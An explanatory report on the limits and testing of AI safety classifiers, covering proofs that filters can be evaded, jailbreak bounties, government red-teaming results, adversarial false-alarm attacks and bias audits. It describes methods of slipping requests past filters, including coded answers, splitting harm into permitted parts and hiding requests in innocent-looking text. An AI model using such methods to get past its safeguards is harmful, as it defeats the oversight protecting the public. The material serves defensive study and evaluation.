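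Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that any filter that judges the meaning of text has some limits that training cannot remove, so better data will not prevent every miss.

By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs damage other computers and others don't, so the theorem applies to this property. A filter that judges code by what it does will therefore be wrong about some programs.

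The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real ones, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard. The theorem also allows for a filter that misses nothing because it blocks every program it cannot prove harmless, though such a filter raises many false alarms.

A classifier can also miss coded answers. Suppose a reader and the assistant have agreed that a remark about the weather means that the doctor is guilty. "Lovely day" is then a spoiler, but a filter that checks only the answer cannot detect it. Glukhov and colleagues generalise this to any reversible code. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second, so a filter without the reader's code cannot rule out that a permitted answer is a forbidden one in disguise. To stop every disguised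 text, it would have to block everything.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter checks only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues state that the strict result does not cover filters that check requests and answers together. An exchange classifier can detect when a user sets up a code, and Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to flag such attempts.

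Reading the whole exchange does not help against harm assembled from permitted parts. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text *w* as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where each *e* is a permitted part and *S* is the way the parts fit together. If the user asks for each part in a separate conversation and already knows *S*, the filter never receives the combination. The argument applies equally to explicit rules, since each part satisfies them. A stricter policy on parts soon makes the model useless, because every text consists of harmless pieces if one cuts it finely enough.

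The user has to know which parts to request and how to combine them. If the parts are single letters, the user must already know the whole text, and the model has contributed nothing. The argument matters most when the parts are large enough to save the user substantial work but still look harmless. How often that happens depends on the field, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend assessing it case by case. They conclude that developers should borrow methods from computer security, such as restricting access and monitoring users.

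### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter usually has far less computing power than the model behind it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that one can construct a model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve. One kind starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times and keeps only the remainder after division by *n* each time. The solution is

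*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

With *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. If *n* is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the two factors, and using more computers at once does not speed up the squaring.

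In the construction, the sender encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle as the key, so the encrypted request looks like random digits. Language models use random numbers to choose their next words, so the sender can have one write an innocent-looking message using the encrypted digits in place of those numbers. The specially built model recovers the digits from the message, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the message from an ordinary one.

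The theorem requires that such puzzles exist, that there are many possible innocent messages, and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot read its internals. Real classifiers often meet the speed condition, because developers design them to use little compute. The theorem does not cover probes, because they read the model's internals. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for more powerful filters, in which the model shares a secret with the malicious user or has a public encryption key.

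Ball and colleagues' result on answers holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model, but it needs a different assumption, that whether an answer is harmful is itself too hard to work out. This might be true of a complicated business plan whose effects appear only later. They acknowledge that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a filter to miss plain instructions for making a weapon.

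### How far the worst-case proofs reach

These proofs concern the worst case. They show that a certain kind of filter must fail on some text, but not how often it fails in practice or how much effort an attacker needs to find such a text. Virus scanners face the same theoretical limits and still stop a lot of malicious software.

This is a strong reply to the puzzle construction for now. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof "may exhibit contrived behavior", and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces a model that decrypts requests hidden in innocent prose. They answer that weaknesses that first looked artificial have later caused real losses, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract. Their warning matters most for a company that puts a filter around a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

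The reply also weakens Glukhov and colleagues' most extreme result, that a user could extract any text one bit at a time from a service that permits only two answers. Extracting a page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 requests, and the model would have to follow the instructions without a mistake.

A filter that checks single messages gives much less protection against harm assembled from larger parts. Assembling harm this way takes no cryptography or specially built model, and the 2025 campaign is evidence that skilled people will do it. The main requirement is expertise, since the user has to plan the work and recognise the useful parts. The filter may therefore still stop a novice who wants help with a weapon and does not know what to ask, but it protects much less against an experienced hacker who wants to work faster.

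A low average miss rate is less reassuring when users can keep trying. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, 300 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from the ones that fail and reuse the ones that work. A fixed test set cannot measure how much this helps them, so the developer also needs testers who can revise their attempts.

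## Testing the classifier against attackers who adapt

A classifier can do well on a fixed set of attacks and fail almost completely against someone who revises them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the public classifier Qwen3Guard both ways. It caught 98.2 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, when they were sent unchanged. But when an automated attacker could revise each request up to 60 times, using the classifier's verdicts, it got 99.7 per cent of them through, in fewer than three tries on average. YuFeng-XGuard, another public classifier, did much worse than Qwen3Guard on the unrevised requests, catching only 75.5 per cent, but about the same under attack, when 99.2 per cent got through.

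A fixed test counts how many texts get through. In an adaptive test, a request counts against the classifier as soon as any version of it gets through:

attack success rate = (1/*n*) × the sum, over *n* requests, of the best result among the attacker's versions.

A result is 1 if the version keeps its harmful intent and the classifier passes it, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the best result, the rate rises as attackers become more skilled. Six other automated attackers, with the same limit of 60 tries, got between 58.7 and 84.2 per cent of the requests past Qwen3Guard. Testing with any one of them would have made the classifier look safer than it is. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can similarly make evaluations of monitors misleading.

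In these tests, an attack counted as a success if the classifier let the request through, whether or not a model would then have given a useful answer. To test a complete service, the developer has to grade the answers too.

### Designing the test

Most large adaptive tests rely on red-teamers, people who attack a system with its developer's permission. The result depends on what they can see, what they earn, which questions they must get the system to answer, and what counts as an answer.

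A tester who can see the classifier's score learns much more from each attempt than an ordinary user, who learns only whether the service blocked the request. If a change lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.75, the tester can build on that change even though the request is still blocked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers these scores, along with early prototypes, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and versions of its models with no protection at all. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access, let the testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so that they could examine the others separately. With this much access, testers can probably find in days what a patient outsider might find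 in months.

Payment affects how far people develop an attack. In the 2024 bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran for Anthropic, participants earned money once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so they had little reason to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, added a bonus for answers with at least three-quarters of the detail, and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions.

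The choice of questions can change the result just as much. In the 2024 bounty, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. A test with only easy questions would have made the same classifiers look much weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered, which rules out many that are merely offensive or alarming.

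To grade an answer, the developer asks a helpful-only model the same question several times. A language model turns the replies into a list of the important points, and another checks how many of them the red-teamer's answer contains. Suppose the helpful-only replies contain 10 of the 12 listed points on average. An answer with 6 points scores 60 per cent of that average, which passes a threshold of half the detail but not a stricter threshold of similar detail. The comparison prevents testers from claiming success with a vague answer.

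Graders make mistakes too. In the 2024 bounty, many of the highest-scoring answers were long and full of general technical background, and Sharma and colleagues believe the graders greatly overrated their usefulness. Some participants had also changed the question so much that it was no longer dangerous. When the team replayed a sample of the prompts against a model with no safety training, only about 16 per cent produced a passing answer. With both classifiers on, 0.5 per cent did, which is about 3 per cent of the prompts that could have worked. The 3 per cent figure is the fairer measure because the other prompts would have failed even without the classifiers.

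### The 2024 bounty and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers, to their two-month bounty. They counted 183 as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Participants had to use a single jailbreak to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

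The team estimated total effort from usage logs and calibrated the estimate against the hours participants reported. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90 per cent range of 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure from the low end of that range, although participants may have overstated their hours.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine had answers to more than six at that level. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000 for partial successes.

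The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be sold as a product. The bounty is good evidence that classifiers can resist a large crowd of attackers if false alarms hardly matter, but much weaker evidence that they can do so while refusing few enough requests for ordinary users to tolerate.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with far fewer false alarms. In an automated test, it refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. The attempts included methods kept out of its training data, and no single method of altering the text worked on all ten questions. However, all the attempts were fixed in advance.

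In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one level held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. The other two got detailed answers to every question but had no jailbreak that met the contest's definition of universal.

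An attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then reuse it, so the effort it takes to find one is more informative than the low rate of one in 300,000 chats. A crowd of this size took most of a week to find one.

The demonstration favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept setting them off. The grader was fairly reliable. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and Anthropic found that corrections would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent.

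### How much one find against thirteen proves

Cunningham and colleagues used bounties to compare four generations of classifiers. They counted an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | Serious finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
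| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | None with full detail |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | None |

The production system's rate is about a quarter of the last generation's, but it rests on a single find. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to attack. Together they had 14 serious finds in 893,000 queries, and 22.2 per cent of the queries went to the production system. Each find would then have had a 22.2 per cent chance of being in that system. The probability of one find or none there is

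0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15.

This is the one-sided *p*-value. If the new system were no better, a result this favourable would turn up about once in seven tries, so the counts alone do not establish an improvement. They are compatible with a new rate anywhere from less than 1 per cent of the old rate to 1.8 times it. If red-teamers had sent about 95,000 more queries without a second find, the *p*-value would have dropped below the usual 0.05.

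The absence of a universal jailbreak in the production system is even weaker evidence. Red-teamers found four in the previous generation. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the chance of finding all four in the older one would be 0.778⁴, or about 37 per cent.

The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer designs as a group. All of them judge each answer together with the request, and they had a combined 8 serious finds in 993,000 queries. The same calculation gives a *p*-value of about 0.045 against the last generation. That comparison needs some caution because it pools systems whose results were already known.

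These calculations also assume that finds are independent, and they probably aren't. Someone who finds one weakness may quickly find a related one, so 13 finds may represent fewer than 13 separate discoveries. The bounties also involved three different Claude models. When testing the cascade and the production system, the team replaced four of the eight questions, supplied sample questions with their grading lists and changed the rewards. The samples should have made attacks easier, but the lower pay for partial successes may have discouraged people from submitting some that would have counted as serious.

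Cunningham and colleagues also compare how long red-teamers took. The only serious find in the production system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest find in any of the other three systems. But the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even when both systems are equally hard to break. Serious finds in the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100.

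According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty on that system had drawn 569,000 queries, more than twice as many as the bounty on the exchange classifier. A large crowd can therefore miss attacks that a few specialists find, and a developer who reported only the bounty results would have overstated the system's strength.

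### What government testers found

Government testers have had far more success than the bounty participants. UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In two tests concerning biological misuse, the testers broke one leading model in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed over seven hours to develop a new attack for another model released six months later. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

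Seven hours is far less than the thousands of hours spent in the bounties, but these testers were experts who often had privileged access. Their experience with earlier systems presumably helped too, and it isn't included in the count. Hours are therefore most useful for comparing systems that the same team has tested under similar conditions.

The protection is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red-teaming, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking one model took roughly five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Developers had focused mostly on a narrow set of dangers, and a classifier trained on biology does little to stop harmful requests about other subjects.

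Greater capability alone did not make models much harder to break. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the progress in defense to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, and says attackers have improved whenever defenders have. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

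Anthropic reported in September 2025 that UK AISI and CAISI had found various weaknesses in its Constitutional Classifiers, both before and after release. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones. The testers also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

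The results from 2026 are mixed. Citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

For Fable 5, a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. Researchers at Amazon reported a further technique after the launch. The size of the public bounty limits what it can prove. Red-teamers found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's last-generation classifiers at a rate of about 0.6 per 100,000 attempts, and at that rate more than half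 of tests this size would find none. The comparison is rough, because those classifiers covered weapons rather than hacking and Anthropic now uses a stricter definition of a universal jailbreak.

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic announced that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement omits the hours of testing, the level of access and the number of successful attacks, so this verdict is difficult to compare with UK AISI's results. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones.

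### What an attack costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may still produce poor answers, because the model has to follow the attacker's instructions while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2 per cent correctly without an attack, 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49 per cent with the other.

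The losses are larger than they look because each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone scores 25 per cent. Without an attack, the model scored 49.2 points above guessing. With the two attacks, it scored only 7.3 and 24 points above guessing, a loss of about 85 and 51 per cent of its advantage. A novice who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would get poor help from the model under either attack.

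The grading described earlier captures only part of this loss, because it gives an answer credit for mentioning the expected points even if the answer also contains mistakes that would ruin an experiment. To measure the loss directly, testers can apply a successful attack to harmless questions with known answers, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and subtract the resulting score from the model's usual one.

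A developer cannot count on jailbreaks to reduce the model's performance, however. The researchers point out that the gap between the two attacks suggests people can find others that reduce it less. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted information that was nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. According to Penligent, the cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill.

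### Retraining on the attacks that worked

The developer can label a successful attack as harmful, add variations and retrain the classifier on them. This helps more if the classifier also learns to recognise other attacks it has not seen.

Qi and colleagues trained a classifier in rounds. In each round, an automated attacker looked for requests that the current classifier missed, and the researchers then trained the classifier on those requests. They kept some families of attack out of the training. Attacks from these unseen families succeeded 54 per cent of the time at an early stage and 26 per cent by the end. The final figure was 38 per cent when the attacker had no feedback from the current classifier, and 49 per cent when it used a fixed collection of attack methods. Retraining therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, and it helped most when the attacker kept adapting.

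The result may overstate how well the method works. The same research team designed the training attacks and the held-out families, so the two may resemble each other more than an outsider's attacks would. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by testing classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was never used for training. If they had split the exchanges at random instead, one person's attempts could have ended up in both the training and test data, and the classifier would have looked better than it was.

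Retraining on attacks alone also makes false alarms more likely, because the classifier may learn that any oddly written request is dangerous. Qi and colleagues therefore disguised harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones and added both to the training data. The finished classifier allowed 98.8 per cent of everyday practical questions and 80 per cent of a harder set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These figures fell to 81.5 and 59 per cent without the disguised harmless examples, and to 58.2 and 25 per cent with no harmless examples at all. Recall rose each time examples were removed, so a developer who measured only recall would have chosen the classifier that blocked the most harmless requests.

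Old attacks remain useful as regression tests, which check that a new version still stops what an earlier one did. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra and added new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are needed because stored attacks can only confirm that old gaps have stayed closed. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement on known kinds of attack comes more from the model's own training than from its classifiers.

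### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may also want a classifier to block harmless requests, for instance to drive customers away from a competitor. Shi, Yin and colleagues tested this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) on four public classifiers that screen images together with text. They made small changes to ordinary photographs, which an attacker could post online for other people to use. If a user uploaded one of these photographs with a harmless request, the classifier would block the request and the user would not know why.

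The researchers had full access to each classifier's weights but did not know what users would write. The classifiers blocked between about 76 and 86 per cent of the realistic requests with the altered pictures, and almost none with the originals. The attack could also make the classifier report a chosen category, such as violent crime, in about 77 to 81 per cent of cases. Compressing or blurring the pictures before classification only reduced the attack's success rate on one classifier from 78.4 per cent to between 61 and 71 per cent.

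The attack required access to the classifier's weights. When the team tried pictures made for one classifier on the other three, fewer than 4 per cent worked. The immediate risk is therefore to services that run a publicly downloadable classifier without changing it. A company that keeps its classifier private is much less exposed to this attack, although the study did not test whether an attacker could get the same result by sending many queries.

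If a service closes accounts after several flags, an attacker could get innocent customers banned. A developer can test for this by asking red-teamers to get harmless content blocked and grading them on false alarms instead of misses.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. A case of this kind has to connect the red-teamers' results to the harm that people might do. One simple way to write the connection is

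expected harm = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × added chance of success × harm if they succeed.

Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with a weapon. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes and is easy to find online, perhaps 90 of them get past the safeguards. If it takes an expert seven hours to develop, perhaps only three have the skill and patience. Everything else equal, the expected harm then falls by a factor of 30. Red-teaming can measure the seven hours, but the estimate of three people is a judgement about who the attackers are. If one of the three publishes the jailbreak, the number may go back to 90 until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

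An attacker's added chance of success depends on how many answers they need. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which making a weapon takes *N* steps in sequence. They assume a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40 per cent chance of partial information, based on their most successful red-teamer, who got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If partial information is useless and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is 0.6ᴺ, which is 0.6 per cent for 10 steps and about 0.004 per cent for 20.

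These small numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If partial information is enough half the time, the chance per step rises to 80 per cent, and the chance of completing 10 steps rises from 0.6 to 10.7 per cent. An attacker may also fill a gap from a textbook, or reword a failed question and try again. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because a universal jailbreak gives the attacker all the steps at once. If the chance of having one is *u*, then

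chance of getting every answer = *u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.6ᴺ.

For 20 steps and a *u* of only 1 per cent, the total is about 1 per cent, more than 250 times the figure without universal jailbreaks. Under this model, nearly all the remaining risk comes from *u*, so halving the success rate on single questions without lowering *u* hardly reduces the risk. The bounties provide only weak limits on *u*, and UK AISI's record suggests that *u* is close to 1 for a skilled team.

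Whoever makes the case therefore has to state which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. A paid crowd with some experienced members is a demanding test of whether the safeguards stop novices. Anthropic also believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and the government teams are a better test than the crowd of whether the safeguards stop those attackers.

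The figures apply only to the version that the red-teamers attacked. Replacing the guarded model, raising the threshold or retraining the classifier can affect all of them. The 60 per cent figure in the 2025 model came from the prototype that refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so a safety case for a classifier with far fewer false alarms would need a new test.

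## Finding out what the classifier actually blocks

Red-teaming measures how well a classifier enforces its policy against people trying to get around it. An audit can also look for decisions unrelated to the policy. A word, a dialect or the name of a group may affect a classifier's decision even though nobody intended it to. Anything that affects the decision but is not in the published policy is an unlisted criterion.

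Suppose the detective-fiction publisher's policy mentions only spoilers. The classifier might also have picked up an accidental criterion. If most of the spoilers in its training data came from novels in which the doctor was the culprit, the word "doctor" would raise the score of any answer. There might be an undisclosed criterion if the publisher told its editors to mark praise for a rival's novels as spoilers but didn't tell readers. There might also be a planted criterion, unknown to both the publisher and its readers, if the contractor who trained the classifier arranged for every answer containing a certain odd phrase to go through.

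Auditors have four main methods, which need different access.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sending pairs of texts that differ in one feature | Permission to send requests, and a way to tell which ones the classifier flagged | Features that nobody thought to test |
| Reading samples of flagged and passed traffic | The service's logs | Criteria that rarely apply |
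| Fitting a readable model to the decisions | Thousands of decisions, preferably with scores | Whatever the simpler model gets wrong |
| Inspecting internal features | The classifier's weights | Features that nobody can interpret |

### Changing one feature at a time

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reviews the long history of accidental criteria in comment moderation. In one collection of tweets used to train hate speech classifiers, 70 per cent of the sexist tweets and 90 per cent of the racist ones each came from a single author, so a classifier could do well by learning an author's style. Other researchers found that classifiers rated harmless sentences as more toxic if they mentioned women, Jews or Muslims, and that features of African-American English were associated with hate speech labels. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of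 the Columbia Convening conference, attributes the problem with group names to unbalanced training data, in which those names often appear in abusive text.

An auditor can test for such a criterion by writing two texts that differ only in the suspected feature and comparing the verdicts. Hartmann and colleagues did this in 2024, as part of a five-million-query audit, with moderation services from Amazon, Google, Google's Jigsaw unit, Microsoft and OpenAI. They replaced words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. But words for Latino people often scored lower than "white".

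Comparing error rates between groups without pairing the texts is easier but can mislead. In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. It also had a very high false-alarm rate for sentences about Muslims, but replacing the words that refer to Muslims barely changed its scores, which ruled out those words as the cause. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in the sentences, such as "Islam", may have caused the false alarms.

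Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the method to four recent language models used as hate speech classifiers. They took 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, and filled each with the names of seven groups. For each group they calculated

excess error = the average, over all templates, of (error for this group − average error for the other six).

If a classifier misses every version of a template, the difference is 0, because the template is simply hard. If it misses only the version about women, the difference is 1.

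All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95 per cent, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models also explained their verdicts. In 22 of 30 templates where the model with the larger gap missed the version about women, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, even though it cited protected status when the same statement was about at least one other group. Such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its verdict, but here they suggest what to test next.

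Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the gap. The definition omits immigrants, and one model stopped recognising much of the hate against them when it was given the definition. A developer therefore has to repeat the paired test after changing a policy, even when the new wording directly addresses the problem.

Apparent differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates. The full benchmark includes reclaimed slurs only for the groups that have reclaimed them, so an unpaired comparison had mixed up the effect of a group's name with that of the slurs.

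The same method could settle some complaints about Fable 5. If security staff suspect that the term "CVE" triggers its cyber classifier, they can send ordinary maintenance requests with and without the term and count the fallbacks for each version. The two versions must have the same meaning, since a request about a specific known flaw may be more sensitive than one about software updates in general.

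### How many texts an audit needs

Flags are rare, so a small test can easily miss a large relative difference. For two separate groups of texts with true flag rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

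| Flag rates to tell apart | Texts needed per group | Flags expected in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | About 765 | 8 and 23 |
| 0.05% and 0.15% | About 15,700 | 8 and 24 |

Both tests need roughly the same number of flags. The rarer flags are, the more harmless requests the auditor has to send to collect them, and modern classifiers flag so few that the auditor may reach a service's usage limits. An auditor can send fewer requests by choosing texts close to the classifier's boundary, where flags are more common, but the result then applies only to such texts.

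Testing each text with and without a word can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that adding the word raises the flag rate from 1 to 3 per cent, and that every text flagged without it is still flagged with it. About 390 pairs are then enough to detect the increase. The verdict will change in only about eight pairs, but always from unflagged to flagged, which would rarely happen by chance.

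Testing many features at once makes chance findings likely. If an auditor tests 100 irrelevant words at a 5 per cent error rate, about five will look significant on average. Dividing the permitted error by 100 solves this, but the auditor then needs about 1,820 texts per group, instead of 765, to distinguish a 1 per cent block rate from a 3 per cent one. The auditor can instead use one set of texts to find suspicious words and a fresh set to confirm them.

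### Reading what the classifier flagged and what it passed

Paired tests find only the features that someone thought to vary. A company with access to its logs can also draw random samples of flagged and passed traffic, hide the classifier's verdicts and ask people to label each text under the policy. Reading the flagged texts shows whether the false alarms have something in common, such as a word or subject. Such a pattern proves little unless the company also checks whether the same words or subjects appear in the passed texts.

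In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited three public classifiers, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, on web sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin. Of these sentences, 72,659 had triggered at least one of four older filters that developers use to clean training data, and 257,210 from the same documents had triggered none. The three classifiers flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent of the sentences that the older filters had passed.

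Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged these sentences for very different reasons. 68.6 per cent of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75.1 per cent of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity. Two products that are both meant to detect unsafe text may therefore block quite different things.

Among sentences that an older filter had flagged, the new classifiers flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people (those whose gender matches their sex at birth):

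| Classifier | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These sentences are not paired, and they evidently differed in more than the people they mentioned. A list of sexual vocabulary also matched more of the transgender mentions (76.8 against 48.5 per cent), so some of the gap may come from sexual content. The figures are a good reason to run a paired test, but they do not measure the effect of the word "transgender" by itself.

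The audit's most extreme figure needs even more caution. Llama Guard flagged 95.9 per cent of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2 per cent for other regions. The analysis included regions with as few as 50 sentences, and rates this close to 100 per cent may reflect repeated text from a few websites.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 per cent of those flagged by the new classifiers. The share of wrong flags in a chat service may be different, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove a document from a collection rather than whether a chatbot should deliver an answer. The students agreed with each other on 85 per cent of their annotations.

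### Describing the decisions with a simpler model

An auditor who has thousands of the classifier's decisions can fit a simple, readable model to them, such as a short list of weighted words or a few yes-or-no questions. If this model predicts the classifier's decisions well, its words or questions may be unlisted criteria. The auditor has to test the model on decisions it was not fitted to. The rate of agreement is a poor measure of success, because a model that never flags anything agrees 99 per cent of the time with a classifier that flags 1 per cent of texts.

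Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The model that never flags has a κ of 0. Suppose another model flags 1 per cent of texts, as the classifier does, and half of its flags match the classifier's. It also agrees with the classifier on 99 per cent of texts, but chance alone would give 98.02 per cent agreement, so its κ is about 0.49.

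Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with the list of sexual vocabulary and found a κ of 0.504 for Qwen3Guard and 0.249 for Llama Guard. The list therefore describes part of what Qwen3Guard does, but the agreement does not prove that the words caused the flags. To test that, the auditor has to return to pairs and remove the words.

People can also use a readable model to describe a single decision. Shapley values divide a text's score among its words or phrases by averaging how much each one adds over every possible order of adding them. Suppose an answer scores 0.1 with "the doctor" and "did it" both hidden, 0.4 with only "the doctor" visible, 0.3 with only "did it" visible, and 0.9 with both visible. "The doctor" adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. The value of "did it" is 0.35, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.8.

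Real sentences have too many word combinations to test them all, so Hartmann and colleagues used an approximation. It still needed more than a million queries, and querying two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests. Group names were among the words that contributed most to false alarms, making up 26 of the top 50 for Google. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to misses, which helps explain why the services often failed to recognise hate expressed without slurs. Because the analysis covered only mistakes, it does not show how often the same words led to correct decisions.

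### Looking inside the classifier

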